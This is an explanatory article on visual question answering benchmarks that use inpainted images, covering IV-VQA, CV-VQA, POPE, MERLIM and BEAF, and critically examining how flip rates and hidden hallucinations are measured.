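# Visual question answering tests built from inpainted and automatically generated images

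## Visual questions, inpainting and what counts as adversarial

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, if a photograph shows two cups on a kitchen table and the question is "How many cups are on the table?", the correct answer is "2". Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA* and released about 250,000 images with some 760,000 questions and ten million answers. Many answers are only a few words long, so a program can score them. Since 2019, researchers have also tested VQA systems by removing, inserting or replacing an object in a photograph so that the result still looks like a photograph. They then ask the same question again and check whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should.

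Most systems tested today are vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts: an image encoder, a large language model and an alignment network that joins them. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, or image tokens. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model then projects these tokens into the space in which the language model represents words, places them in one sequence with the question, and generates the answer token by token. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, align them on images with captions, and then tune the combined model on instructions about images. So the language model has learned from text what kitchens usually contain before it receives any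 picture of one. A model's priors are the expectations it has about an object or scene before it receives the image.

### High scores without looking

A program can score well on visual questions using only priors about which answers are common. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, counted the answers in the original VQA dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, scored 87%. "Yes" was so often correct because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and they rarely asked about objects, such as a clock tower, that weren't in it.

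To remedy this, they paired photographs. For each image and question, workers looked through 24 similar images for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must get at least one of the two wrong. The strongest model they tried, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. Those models are long obsolete, but the paired dataset is still in use as VQA v2.

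Current benchmarks share the problem to different degrees. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six widely used benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Part of that is luck, since a blind guess can be right on a multiple-choice question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows how large that part can be. For 61% of its multiple-choice questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, but five models guessing uniformly at random would have reached 70%. On its open-ended questions, which have no such chance level, the figure was 17.5%. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it, so the image added at most eight points for the weakest model. By contrast,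 *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports questions on which the accuracy of six open-weight models fell to roughly 1–9% without the image.

Withholding the whole image is a crude test, though, and a model can pass it for the wrong reason. Lan and colleagues used POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Without an image, seven models dropped to between 50% and 57%, close to chance. But when they deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, two of the models lost only about three points. Because the encoder may already have mixed information between tokens, they also blacked out three quarters of the image itself, and accuracy was still 76–81%. The models clearly use the image, but they may not need to see the object in the question, because a rough impression of the scene is often enough.

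To find out whether an answer depends on one object, a tester has to change only that object. People had already done this by rearranging clipart scenes, but Goyal and colleagues judged such fine editing impossible for real photographs. They had workers look for a similar picture with a different answer instead, and for 22% of the questions the workers found none. For example, it is hard to find pictures of bananas that are not yellow. Inpainting has since made it possible to edit single objects in photographs.

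### How inpainting changes a photograph

Inpainting fills a marked region of an image with new content that fits its surroundings. The inputs are the image x and a mask m, a map of the same height and width with 1 at every pixel that may change and 0 everywhere else. To take a cup off the table, the editor sets the mask to 1 over the cup. LaMa, the network that Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021), in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions*, introduced, blanks out the masked pixels, stacks the mask on the three colour channels as a fourth, and returns a complete picture in a single pass. Call that output G(x,m). The edited image is then a composite of the two:

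x' = m·G(x,m) + (1−m)·x

The sum is computed separately for each pixel. Where the cup stood, m is 1, so the second term is zero and the pixel comes from the network. On the far side of the table, m is 0 and the original pixel is kept. Some papers, including *RePaint* (2022) and *GuidPaint* (2025), instead use 1 to mark the pixels to keep, which swaps the two terms.

The photograph doesn't show what was behind the cup, so many different fills are equally good. Suvorov and colleagues point out that a network trained only to reproduce the hidden pixels exactly will average the possibilities and produce a blur. They instead compared images by higher-level features and added a second network that learns to tell filled patches from real ones.

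That second device comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to detect them. *Adversarial Scene Editing* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2018) used a GAN for object removal. One part of the system proposes the mask and another fills it, and the training data need only list which objects each image contains, without outlines. LaMa deals with large holes. An ordinary convolutional filter in the middle of a wide hole covers only missing pixels, so LaMa works partly on the image's frequencies, which lets even its early layers draw on the whole picture. It also takes little compute, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses it for a method that needs around a thousand altered copies of each image, though the paper notes that diffusion models give better-looking results. MAT (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a transformer that fills the hole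 from its edges inwards. At first it attends only to patches with visible content, and each round of attention adds neighbouring patches to the usable set. A random input lets it produce several fills for the same hole. All of these networks continue the background and take no description of what to paint, so a tester can use them to remove a cup but not to put a teapot in its place.

Mask-guided diffusion models can generate the teapot. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. *RePaint* preserves the rest of the photograph by pasting the known pixels back at every step, with noise added to match that stage. The pasted and generated parts tend not to match at first, so the algorithm adds noise again and repeats the step several times until they do. Given a text prompt as well as a mask, a diffusion model can paint a named object or setting. The survey *Instruction-based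 Image Editing* (2026) describes pipelines that cut out the foreground, invert the mask, and use the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to paint a new background.

Newer editors work without a mask. The user writes an instruction such as "make the weather sunny", and the model can redraw the whole picture. In a comparison in *MCIE* (2026), an editor given this instruction also altered buildings across the image. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows edits that made a person prettier and moved an elephant, though neither change was requested. According to *SR-Edit* (2026), backgrounds, textures and faces may change even when the requested edit succeeds. This is a serious problem for a test, because if the answer changes too, nobody can tell which change to the image was responsible. The composite formula prevents unintended changes outside the mask, but it cannot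 prevent artefacts such as the shadow left behind by a removed cup.

### Four meanings of "adversarial"

Papers on edited images often call their tests adversarial, a word with at least four meanings in this field, not counting its use in GANs, where it describes a way of training. The oldest meaning refers to pixel noise. An attacker with access to a model computes how to alter each pixel so that the output changes, but keeps the alterations too small for a person to notice, so a picture of two cups still looks the same.

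People can also write adversarial questions. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had workers question a live VQA model about a photograph until it gave a wrong answer, which took about five attempts on average. Other workers then checked that the question was valid and the answer was wrong. The resulting dataset, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions. Humans scored 91% on its test set, and the model the workers had fooled scored 10%. A second copy of the same architecture, trained from a different random seed, scored 27%. Questions picked because one model fails them therefore exaggerate how badly that model does, even compared with a copy of it, though Sheng and colleagues note that they tuned the other models, but not this one, on AdVQA's validation questions. Still, 27% was no better than always giving the most common answer for each type of question,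 so the weakness was real across the models of 2021.

In its third use, "adversarial" describes unaltered photographs that models get wrong. NaturalBench, a test from 2024, collects ordinary pictures with questions that models answer incorrectly. POPE's "adversarial" setting also uses unaltered photographs, with questions chosen to be difficult.

In tests built from inpainted images, "adversarial" describes a plausible edit, one that anyone can see, that leaves a believable scene and that should have a predictable effect on the answer. The edit need not be optimised against any model. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) chose which objects to remove by fixed rules about the question, the objects in the picture and their size, without consulting the models they were testing. Other researchers search for the edits that a given model handles worst. A failure rate under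 fixed rules estimates how often a model fails on a certain kind of edit, whereas a failure rate after a search is closer to a count of the failures the search found.

### One photograph, two questions

Agarwal and colleagues divide edits into invariant ones, which should leave the answer unchanged, and covariant ones, which should alter it in a known way. Suppose a photograph shows two people on a beach beside a blue surfboard, and an inpainting model removes one of the people. The removal is invariant for the question "What colour is the surfboard?", because the answer should still be "blue". The same removal is covariant for "How many people are there?", because the answer should go from "2" to "1". Whether an edit is invariant or covariant therefore depends on both the question and the change to the image.

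An edited pair consists of the original photograph, an edited version and a question shared by both. Testers can learn things from the pair that they cannot learn from a single image. If a model says the surfboard is "blue" in the original and "red" once a bystander has been removed, it was relying on something other than the surfboard, even if its first answer was right. A model that still answers "2" after one of the counted objects has been removed may never have counted. Testers cannot ask about the surfboard's colour if the edit removes the surfboard itself, because the question then has no answer.

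Lan and colleagues ran a covariant test in 2026. They took photographs that contained the object in a POPE question, had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated, and asked again whether the object was there, so the correct answer changed from "yes" to "no". Six open-weight models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, with Qwen3-VL-4B the lowest and the much older LLaVA-1.5-7B the highest. These answers are errors only if Gemini 3 replaced every instance of the object, so reliable records of what each photograph contains would be useful.

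### COCO's labels and POPE's questions

Most of those records come from COCO, a dataset that Lin, Maire and colleagues built from photographs of everyday scenes and described in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). It has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects, and each object normally has its own outline, which can serve as a mask for editing the image. Eight workers checked each image for each category, and a category was kept if any of them spotted it. One worker then drew each outline, and three to five others judged it. Only about one in three workers passed the training task required to draw outlines. The 2014 release covers 80 categories. It leaves out hats, shoes, windows and doors, among others, so testers cannot use COCO to check whether these are present. Where an image shows a dense crowd or a heap of bananas, the workers outlined the first 10 to 15 and marked the rest as one region,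 so exact counts are unreliable there.

Li, Du and colleagues turned these labels into a test of hallucination, meaning answers that assert something the image does not show. POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, takes 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three concern labelled objects, and the answer is "yes". The other three concern objects without a label, and the answer is "no". POPE has three ways of picking the absent objects:

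- at random;
- by how common they are in the whole dataset ("popular");
- by how often they appear alongside the objects that really are in the picture ("adversarial").

A typical adversarial question asks whether there is a chair in an image of a dining table without one. In 2023 the best model in the study, InstructBLIP, scored 88.7%, 81.4% and 74.4% on the three settings, while LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions.

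Scores have since risen so far that labelling errors noticeably affect the results. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels for all 500 POPE images. Of the questions whose official answer is "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous; for "no" the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. After correction, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after one view of the image. Of 234 such answers marked wrong under POPE's original labels, 137 are right under the corrected labels and 41 are excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 real mistakes.

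The "no" labels are least reliable in the adversarial setting, where 2.2% are wrong and 7.3% are ambiguous, compared with 0.3% and 1.3% for objects chosen at random. An object that usually belongs in a scene is more likely to be there, half hidden, where the annotators missed it. Edited images have the same problem, because an editor that removes every chair outlined in COCO will leave any unlabelled chair in the background, and a model that then answers "yes" is right.

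## Removing objects the question does not depend on, and objects it counts

Agarwal and colleagues describe their 2019 study, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, as the first systematic one to edit VQA images automatically at scale. They built two sets of edited pairs, IV-VQA for invariant edits and CV-VQA for covariant edits on counting questions. A program chose the objects, and the GAN of Shetty and colleagues removed them. They started with about 658,000 questions from VQA v2, all about COCO photographs, so the program had outlines of the labelled objects.

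### How the program chooses an object

VQA v2 has ten human answers per question, and the program first discards every question whose ten answers are not identical, which leaves about a third. These are easier than average. SAAA, one of the three models in the study, scored 61% on all VQA v2 validation questions and 70% on the unanimous ones.

The program then identifies which objects the question and answer mention. People rarely use the names of COCO's 80 categories, so the researchers compiled a long list of words that map to them. "Man", "lady", "player" and "he" all map to person. "Bottle" and "drink" map to wine glass, and even "eating" and "fruit" map to donut. A broad list is safer because a missing synonym could cause the program to delete the object the question is about, while an unnecessary word only prevents a few edits.

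Any labelled category that the question and answer don't mention can be removed, subject to two limits. The GAN tended to distort the picture when it filled large holes, so the largest instance of the category must cover less than 10% of the image. The category must also stay clear of the objects that the question mentions:

overlap = area(M_target ∩ M_QA) / area(M_QA)

M_target is the mask of all instances of the category considered for removal, and M_QA is the mask of the object in the question or answer. The program enlarges both masks slightly before comparing them. If the overlap is below 10%, the GAN removes every instance of the category.

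Suppose the beach photograph with two people and a blue surfboard measures 640 by 480 pixels (307,200 in all) and also shows a dog and a large umbrella. The question is "What colour is the surfboard?", and all ten people answered "blue". The program cannot remove the surfboard, but it can consider removing the people, the dog and the umbrella. The umbrella covers 40,000 pixels, or 13% of the image, which is too large to remove. The larger of the two people covers 18,000 pixels (5.9%) and the dog 6,000 (2%), so the people and the dog are small enough. The surfboard's enlarged mask has 12,000 pixels. The people's masks cover 900 of them (7.5%), which is allowed, but the dog sits in front of the board and covers 1,800 (15%), which is too many. The program therefore makes one edited image, without the two people, and the answer should still be "blue". Overlap is measured as a share of the surfboard's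 mask, so the same 900 pixels would have ruled out the people if that mask had only 9,000 pixels.

These rules produced 376,511 invariant edits: 256,604 for training, 11,668 for validation and 108,239 for testing. About 71% of the unanimous questions allowed at least one edit, and these averaged 2.4 edits each, so photographs with many kinds of objects weigh more heavily in the results. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses similar rules, removing COCO objects that cover 1.5–20% of the image and barely overlap with any other labelled object.

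The weak point is the assumption that an object nobody mentions is irrelevant. All three annotators agreed that the answer still held for 91% of a sample of edits, but an edit can remove good evidence for an answer without making it wrong. The question "What sport is this?" doesn't mention a ball, and a person could still answer it from the pitch and the players. In one of the study's examples, all three models switched to "tennis" when the ball was removed from a football field. The new answer is wrong, but the ball was a reasonable clue to use.

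### Removing one of the counted objects

For CV-VQA, the program picks questions that contain "many" or "number of" and have a numeric answer. It removes one instance of the counted object, so the answer should fall from n to n−1. COCO must list exactly as many instances as the ten annotators counted, which excludes most crowds and unlabelled objects. The removed instance must again cover less than 10% of the image, and its enlarged mask must not touch the other instances' masks.

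In the beach image, COCO's labels and the annotators' answers both give two people. The program can remove either person if they stand apart, which gives two edits with the correct answer "1", but it can't make any edits if one has an arm around the other. Only 29% of the unanimous counting questions passed. CV-VQA has 12,696 edits: 8,555 for training, 398 for validation and 3,743 for testing.

### What the three models did

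A flip is an inconsistent pair of answers. On IV-VQA, a model flips if its answer about the edited image differs from its answer about the original. On CV-VQA, it flips if the second answer is not exactly one less than the first. Neither definition depends on whether the answers are correct, so a model that counts five people and then four is consistent even if there were two and then one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted the flips into right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong.

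The three models, all long obsolete, represent the main designs of the time. CNN+LSTM combines one summary of the whole image with one of the question. SAAA adds attention, which weights parts of the image according to the question. SNMN breaks the question into steps and runs a small network module for each. The figures below are percentages on the test sets, and accuracy is measured on unedited images.

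| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IV-VQA (irrelevant object removed)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| All flips | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Right to wrong | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong to right | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Wrong to wrong | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| **CV-VQA (one counted object removed)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.4 | 49.9 | 47.9 |
| All flips | 81.4 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Right to wrong | 28.7 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
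| Wrong to right | 20.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |
| Wrong to wrong | 32.1 | 21.4 | 23.1 |

Average accuracy shows almost none of the models' instability on IV-VQA. The edits changed more than one in six of CNN+LSTM's answers, but each model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because almost as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

SAAA was the most accurate model, four points ahead of SNMN, but its answers flipped slightly more often. I would not read much into the order of these two, because it depends on a training setting.

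When the researchers retrained SNMN at a lower learning rate, its accuracy rose to 67.7%. But on a slightly stricter version of the test, its flips also rose, from 6.4% to 8.1%, above SAAA's 7.5%. This still supports the broader point, since the same architecture became both more accurate and less stable.

The models mostly flipped on different edits. About a quarter of the test edits (27,621) flipped at least one of the three models. The three flip rates add up to only 32%, so at least 73% of the edits that flipped any model flipped just one. If botched images had caused most of the flips, the models should have flipped on the same edits more often.

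Agarwal and colleagues write that in more than 75% of cases, a model that could count n objects could not count n−1 after the edit. But the flip rate behind this claim covers all edits, including those where the model had miscounted the original. Their table does give a lower bound on how often a model failed after counting the original correctly. For SAAA, 31.7% of edits were right-to-wrong flips and 21.6% were not flips, so it had counted the original correctly in at most 53.3% of cases and failed on at least 59% of those. The bound for the other two models is 61%, which is still a very poor result.

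Wrong-to-right flips in CV-VQA can occur without the model responding to the edit. If a model answers "2" for three giraffes and "2" again after one is removed, its first answer is wrong and its second is right. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that such flips show counting gets easier without misleading objects.

### Whether a flip shows reliance on the removed object

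On IV-VQA, the researchers' main argument for spurious reliance is also based on wrong-to-right flips, where the model answers wrongly on the original image and correctly on the edited one. CNN+LSTM was wrong on 39.8% of the originals. If it had not used the removed object, and the edit had only changed its answer at random among 3,000 possible answers, the new answer would be right once in 3,000 times. Wrong-to-right flips would then make up 39.8% × 1/3,000 = 0.013% of cases. The actual rate was 6.9%, about 500 times as high. The researchers conclude that the model had based those wrong answers on the removed object.

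That baseline is far too low, because a small disturbance doesn't change the answer at random. The model scores all 3,000 answers and gives the highest-scoring one. If "white" scores 0.41 for the surfboard, "blue" 0.39 and "seven" almost nothing, a slight change anywhere in the picture can make "blue" the answer. A yes/no question has only one plausible alternative, so a wrong answer that flips will nearly always become right.

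The study's figures fit this explanation. When a wrong answer flipped, the new one was right 64–69% of the time, depending on the model. Assuming accuracy on the edited questions was similar to accuracy overall, wrong answers also flipped roughly two to three times as often as right ones, as they would if they were closer calls. But reliance on the removed object could produce the same pattern, so these figures don't establish which explanation is correct.

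Other evidence in the study is just as inconclusive. Object size hardly mattered. CNN+LSTM's right-to-wrong rate was about 7% for objects covering less than 1% of the image and 8.7% for those covering 9–10%. SAAA's attention maps were too diffuse to show which object it had used. The individual examples are more persuasive. Removing a pink umbrella corrected the models' answers about the colour of a balloon, and removing some dogs corrected their answers about whether there was a cat. But the study gives only selected examples, not how often the original wrong answer described the removed object.

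It also lacks a control in which the GAN fills in a patch of empty beach of the same size. Later work suggests that such a control would produce many flips. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. On NaturalBench, 4–8% of these shifts changed the answers of five open-weight models, and 8% changed GPT-4o's. These rates are close to the flip rates of SAAA and SNMN, although the models and questions differ. Not all of these flips were near-ties. In one example, the probability of "yes" swung widely as the image moved by a few pixels. Still, a model's visual stability on a question correlated strongly with its confidence (0.76).

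Ordinary image corruptions can also correct answers, even though they remove no objects. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), mild corruptions turned 1.8% of answers on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. With multiple-choice questions, a changed answer has a fair chance of being correct. Inpainting can itself change a model's output. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026), a diffusion model restored damaged images, and artefacts in the restored areas led a captioning model to name different objects or attributes, even where the restoration looked coherent.

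A driving experiment shows how much random variation can matter. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and measured how far the planned path of a driving model, Alpamayo 1, moved. In 49.3% of cases the removal brought the model's best path closer to the one the car had taken, about what one would expect from a disturbance with no particular direction. When they ranked the objects in each scene by influence and repeated the runs with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank. The model plans paths and does not answer questions, but testers of any model that samples its output need to know how much that output varies on the same image before they attribute a change to an edit.

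### Training on the edited images

Agarwal and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on original and edited images together, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on originals alone. For the invariant edits, they used only cases with zero overlap. They trained specialised versions for questions beginning "what color is the", "is there a", "is this a" and "how many", and for counting questions in general. Flips fell in all 15 comparisons, from 12.7% to 9.8% for CNN+LSTM on "is this a" questions, but only from 12.8% to 12.6% for SAAA on counting. Accuracy on the original images changed by less than two percentage points.

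Training on all question types together helped less. The flip rate fell from 17.2% to 16.1% for CNN+LSTM, from 7.5% to 7.1% for SAAA and from 8.1% to 7.7% for SNMN, and SAAA lost a point of accuracy. A low flip rate on invariant edits does not by itself show that a model answers well, because a model that always gives the same answer never flips. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021), a stronger penalty on inconsistency raised SAAA's consistency on IV-VQA to as much as 98%, but accuracy fell by 6–7%.

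The gains on counting were much larger. With both kinds of edits in the training data, SAAA's counting flips fell from 77.7% to 52.7% and CNN+LSTM's from 83.8% to 59.6%. SNMN's fell to 51.9%, from a rate the paper gives as 77.1% in the text and 73.1% in a table. With the counting edits alone, the rates fell further, to 45.9% for SAAA, 50.7% for CNN+LSTM and 44.2% for SNMN.

Yet the models did not get better at counting objects in real photographs. SAAA's accuracy on counting questions about unedited photographs was 50.9% before training on both sets and 50.5% after, and the other two models barely changed either. The models may have partly learned to recognise the patches filled in by the GAN. In the counting edits, the correct answer is always one lower after a patch is filled in, so a model could learn to give a lower number whenever it detects a patch. The invariant edits contain patches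 that leave the count unchanged, which would make this shortcut less useful, and there were more flips when the researchers added them. But adding them also made counting edits a smaller part of the training data, which could also have increased the flips.

### Later models

The next generation of models, pretrained on large collections of images and captions, flipped far less often on counting edits. Li, Gan and Liu (2020) tested UNITER and several variants of it in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*. These models flipped on 6.7–8.5% of the invariant edits, about the same as SAAA and SNMN, but on only 36–41% of the counting edits. *Correlation Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that nine pretrained models flipped on 9–27% of the invariant edits and 24–35% of the counting edits.

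Flip rates from different papers are hard to compare. The base version of UNITER flipped on 41% of counting edits in the first paper and 30% in the second. The 30% figure doesn't fit with the accuracy reported beside it, which fell by 36 points between the original and edited images. Every correct answer that becomes wrong is a flip, so flips should be at least as common as the net loss of correct answers. The second paper divides flips by "the total number of all samples", which may include the originals and so lower the rate.

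Nobody appears to have repeated the invariant test under the same rules on the leading vision-language models of 2025 or 2026. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method. It also mapped words to the 80 COCO categories, and it removed the objects with a diffusion model. But it tested small models built on DistilGPT2, an older, compact language model, and it chose objects mentioned in a human explanation of the answer, so the removed objects may well have been relevant to the question. One model correctly answered that a picture did not show the ocean, with a dog in the water as the reason, but changed its answer to "yes" when the dog was removed. Accuracy was 2.5 to 5.4 points lower after the removals than after two pixel-noise attacks.

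*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on counting. It asked each model the same question about two images that differed in the number of objects, and gave credit only if both answers were right. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 85.6% of these pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 43.2%, and the small open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3.4%. On CV-VQA, each of the three models from 2019 can have got both images right for at most 22% of the edits. However, the two tests differ a great deal. Three quarters of all pairs in VisualFLIP are computer-rendered, and the rest are edited images from a set of visual mathematics problems. The VisualFLIP scores above come from separate calls for each image. When Zhu and colleagues showed both images in one conversation, Gemini 3.5 Flash still solved 80.8% of the counting pairs, but Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 83.6% to 43.2%.

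## Removing the object the question asks about

If a question is only about whether an object is in the picture, a tester can remove the object. For example, a model may correctly answer "yes" to "Is there a surfboard in the image?" when shown the photograph of the surfboard on the beach. An inpainting model then replaces the surfboard with sand, so the correct answer becomes "no". If the tested model still answers "yes", its first answer is also in doubt, because it might have said the same whether or not the surfboard was there.

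After this result, the model's correct answer on the original photograph is no longer good evidence that it saw the surfboard, though it may have seen it there and guessed from the beach only in the edited version. A test with only the original photograph would have given the model full credit. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning to clean its data. It studies how models locate objects, so it removes one object from each COCO image to find the cases where a model still detects the object from context alone.

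*Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "hidden hallucination" for a correct answer with no basis in the image. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, which shows up as a wrong answer, a hidden one is scored as correct. It can be detected only when the object is removed from the image and the model still gives the same answer.

### Object lists before and after a removal

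Villa and colleagues built MERLIM, a benchmark that looks for hidden hallucinations, using photographs from COCO's validation set. MAT, the transformer described earlier, removes one object instance at a time along its COCO outline, and automatic checks then screen the result. The 4,183 photographs yielded 31,373 edited images and more than 300,000 image-question pairs. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) notes that MAT may leave visible artefacts in some images.

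In one of MERLIM's three tasks, the model lists the objects in an image in response to five differently worded prompts. A program extracts the nouns from the model's reply, discards words for places such as "street", and looks for the remaining nouns, or their synonyms, among the labels of COCO and of LVIS, which has labels for many more categories. Precision is the share of the listed objects that are in the image.

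In one example, a small tennis racquet lies near a child's leg at the edge of a cluttered scene. InstructBLIP lists the racquet both before and after MAT removes it. To measure how common this is, Villa and colleagues compared precision before and after removal. They used only the edits that removed a category completely, since a model should still list "cup" if one of two cups remains. The precision of the best models fell by 8.05% on average.

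That figure is not the share of hidden hallucinations, because precision can fall even if a model notices every removal. Suppose a model lists ten objects, five of which are in the image, so its precision is 50%. MAT then removes one of those five. If the model still lists it, precision falls to 4/10, or 40%. If the model correctly drops it, precision still falls, to 4/9, or 44%, because the five wrong objects are still on the list. A precision of 50% is realistic, since only two of the seven models in the December 2023 version of *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* scored above it. The average also includes lists that never mentioned the removed object and so had nothing to correct. It would be more informative to take only the lists that named the object in the original image and count how many still named it after the removal.

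### Which answer counts as correct

The second task is about relationships between objects, such as whether a child has a tennis racquet. The relationships come from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people labelled how the objects in a picture relate. ChatGPT turned each label into a yes/no question, so "skateboard has wheels" became "Does the skateboard have wheels?" On the curated set, the harder of two sets of questions, LLaVA-1.5 got 62.1% right on the original photographs and 24.9% on the edited ones.

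This is MERLIM's most dramatic result, but it depends on what the correct answers were. If a photograph shows two skateboards and MAT removes one, the answer to a question about wheels may still be "yes" because of the other. To avoid this, when a photograph contained two or more instances of an object, the researchers replaced its noun in the question with the name of an object that was not in the photograph. For the random set, they drew the new object at random from COCO's categories, which produced questions like "Does a clock have wheels?" For the curated set, ChatGPT chose an object that made the question plausible, as in "Does the water bottle have a sticker?" According to the paper, the correct answer to such a question is always "no", because nothing in the image supports the relationship any more.

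The correct answer for the edited images is "no", but LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to about 75% of the curated questions. The correct answers for the original images are less clear. If a question asks about an object that was never in the photograph, the answer was "no" before the edit too. If every question is like this, removing an object roughly doubled the model's rate of "yes" answers about false relationships, from 38% to 75%. That would be a strange effect, and it would not be a hidden hallucination, because "yes" was already wrong for the original image.

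The other possibility is that many of the original questions kept their nouns and had the answer "yes". The fall is then easier to explain, but it is weak evidence about vision. A program that ignored the image and said "yes" to a random 75% of the questions would also score 25% on the edited set, and it would score 62% on the originals if "yes" were correct for 74% of them. The repository page for *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* offers the edited images for download but doesn't describe an answer key. In either case, the 37-point fall doesn't measure how often LLaVA-1.5 kept reporting a relationship that the edit had removed.

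LLaVA-1.5 seems to have tended to say "yes". MERLIM includes a negated version of each question, such as "Does the bicycle not have wheels?", for which the expected answer on an edited image is "yes". In the December 2023 version, whose figures differ slightly, the model said "yes" to 76% of the ordinary curated questions about edited images and to 80% of the negated ones, so it must have said "yes" to both versions of a question at least 56% of the time. InstructBLIP with a 13-billion-parameter language model tended to say "no", and gave that answer to both versions at least 59% of the time. Some of these "no" answers may be less contradictory than they look, since an English speaker can say "no" to agree with a negative question ("No, it doesn't").

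The other models lost much less accuracy than LLaVA-1.5. On the curated set, InstructBLIP-13B fell from 75.9% to 70.4% and BLIP2 from 67.8% to 61.2%. The researchers also gave the questions to language models without any image. When ChatGPT 3.5 answered yes or no instead of "I don't know", it was right 80% of the time on the random set but only 56% on the curated set. Many of the random questions could therefore be answered from general knowledge about clocks and wheels, so the curated questions are a better test of whether a model uses the image.

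In the last task, counting, a model must answer "How many books are there?" with a number and then confirm it in a second question, such as "Are there five books?" The edited image contains one book fewer. In the first version of the paper, every model's average error was larger on the edited images. But average error is an indirect sign of whether a model detected the removal, because a model that counted too few books in the original image has a smaller error on the edited one if it repeats its answer. The flip rate of CV-VQA avoids this problem.

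### Scoring the two answers as a pair

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024), short for "before-after", asks only whether an object is present and scores the answers for the original and edited images together. The researchers started from the 500 COCO images used in POPE. To make the masks, they gave each object's bounding box to SAM, a model that finds the exact region an object occupies, because COCO's own outlines often miss parts of the object and would leave them in the image. They widened each mask to leave a margin and filled it in with LaMa, which they preferred to diffusion models because it was better at removing objects. The pipeline removes every instance of a category at once, since "yes" would still be correct if, for example, a second cup remained. Annotators then sorted the results and retouched the poor ones by hand.

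The finished dataset has 1,727 edited images and 26,118 image-question pairs, 5,653 about the originals and 20,465 about the edits. Each edited image has about twelve questions, and only one category has been removed from it, so most questions are about other objects.

For a removed object, the correct answers are "yes" and then "no". Let N be the number of such pairs, and let n(yes, no) be the number in which the model said "yes" to the original and "no" to the edit. The four possible combinations give these scores:

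True Understanding: TU = 100 · n(yes, no) / N

Ignorance: IG = 100 · n(no, yes) / N

Positive Stubbornness: SBp = 100 · n(yes, yes) / N

Negative Stubbornness: SBn = 100 · n(no, no) / N

Every pair falls into exactly one of the four, so they add up to 100. Total Stubbornness is SBp + SBn.

Indecision covers the questions about objects that the edit did not touch, whose answers should stay the same. If M is the number of those pairs, then

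ID = 100 · (right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right) / M

This is close to the flip rate of IV-VQA. Finally, an overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of TU and 100 − ID, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 / (1/TU + 1/(100 − ID))

Scaled to 1,000 removals, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answers "yes" for the original image and "no" for the edited one in 243 cases. It answers "yes" both times in 720 cases, answers "no" both times in 35, and gets both wrong in 2. It is therefore right about 963 of the originals (243 + 720) but only 278 of the edited images (243 + 35). In 720 of the 963 cases it first answered correctly (75%), it still answers "yes" after the object is removed, and these cases are the candidates for hidden hallucination.

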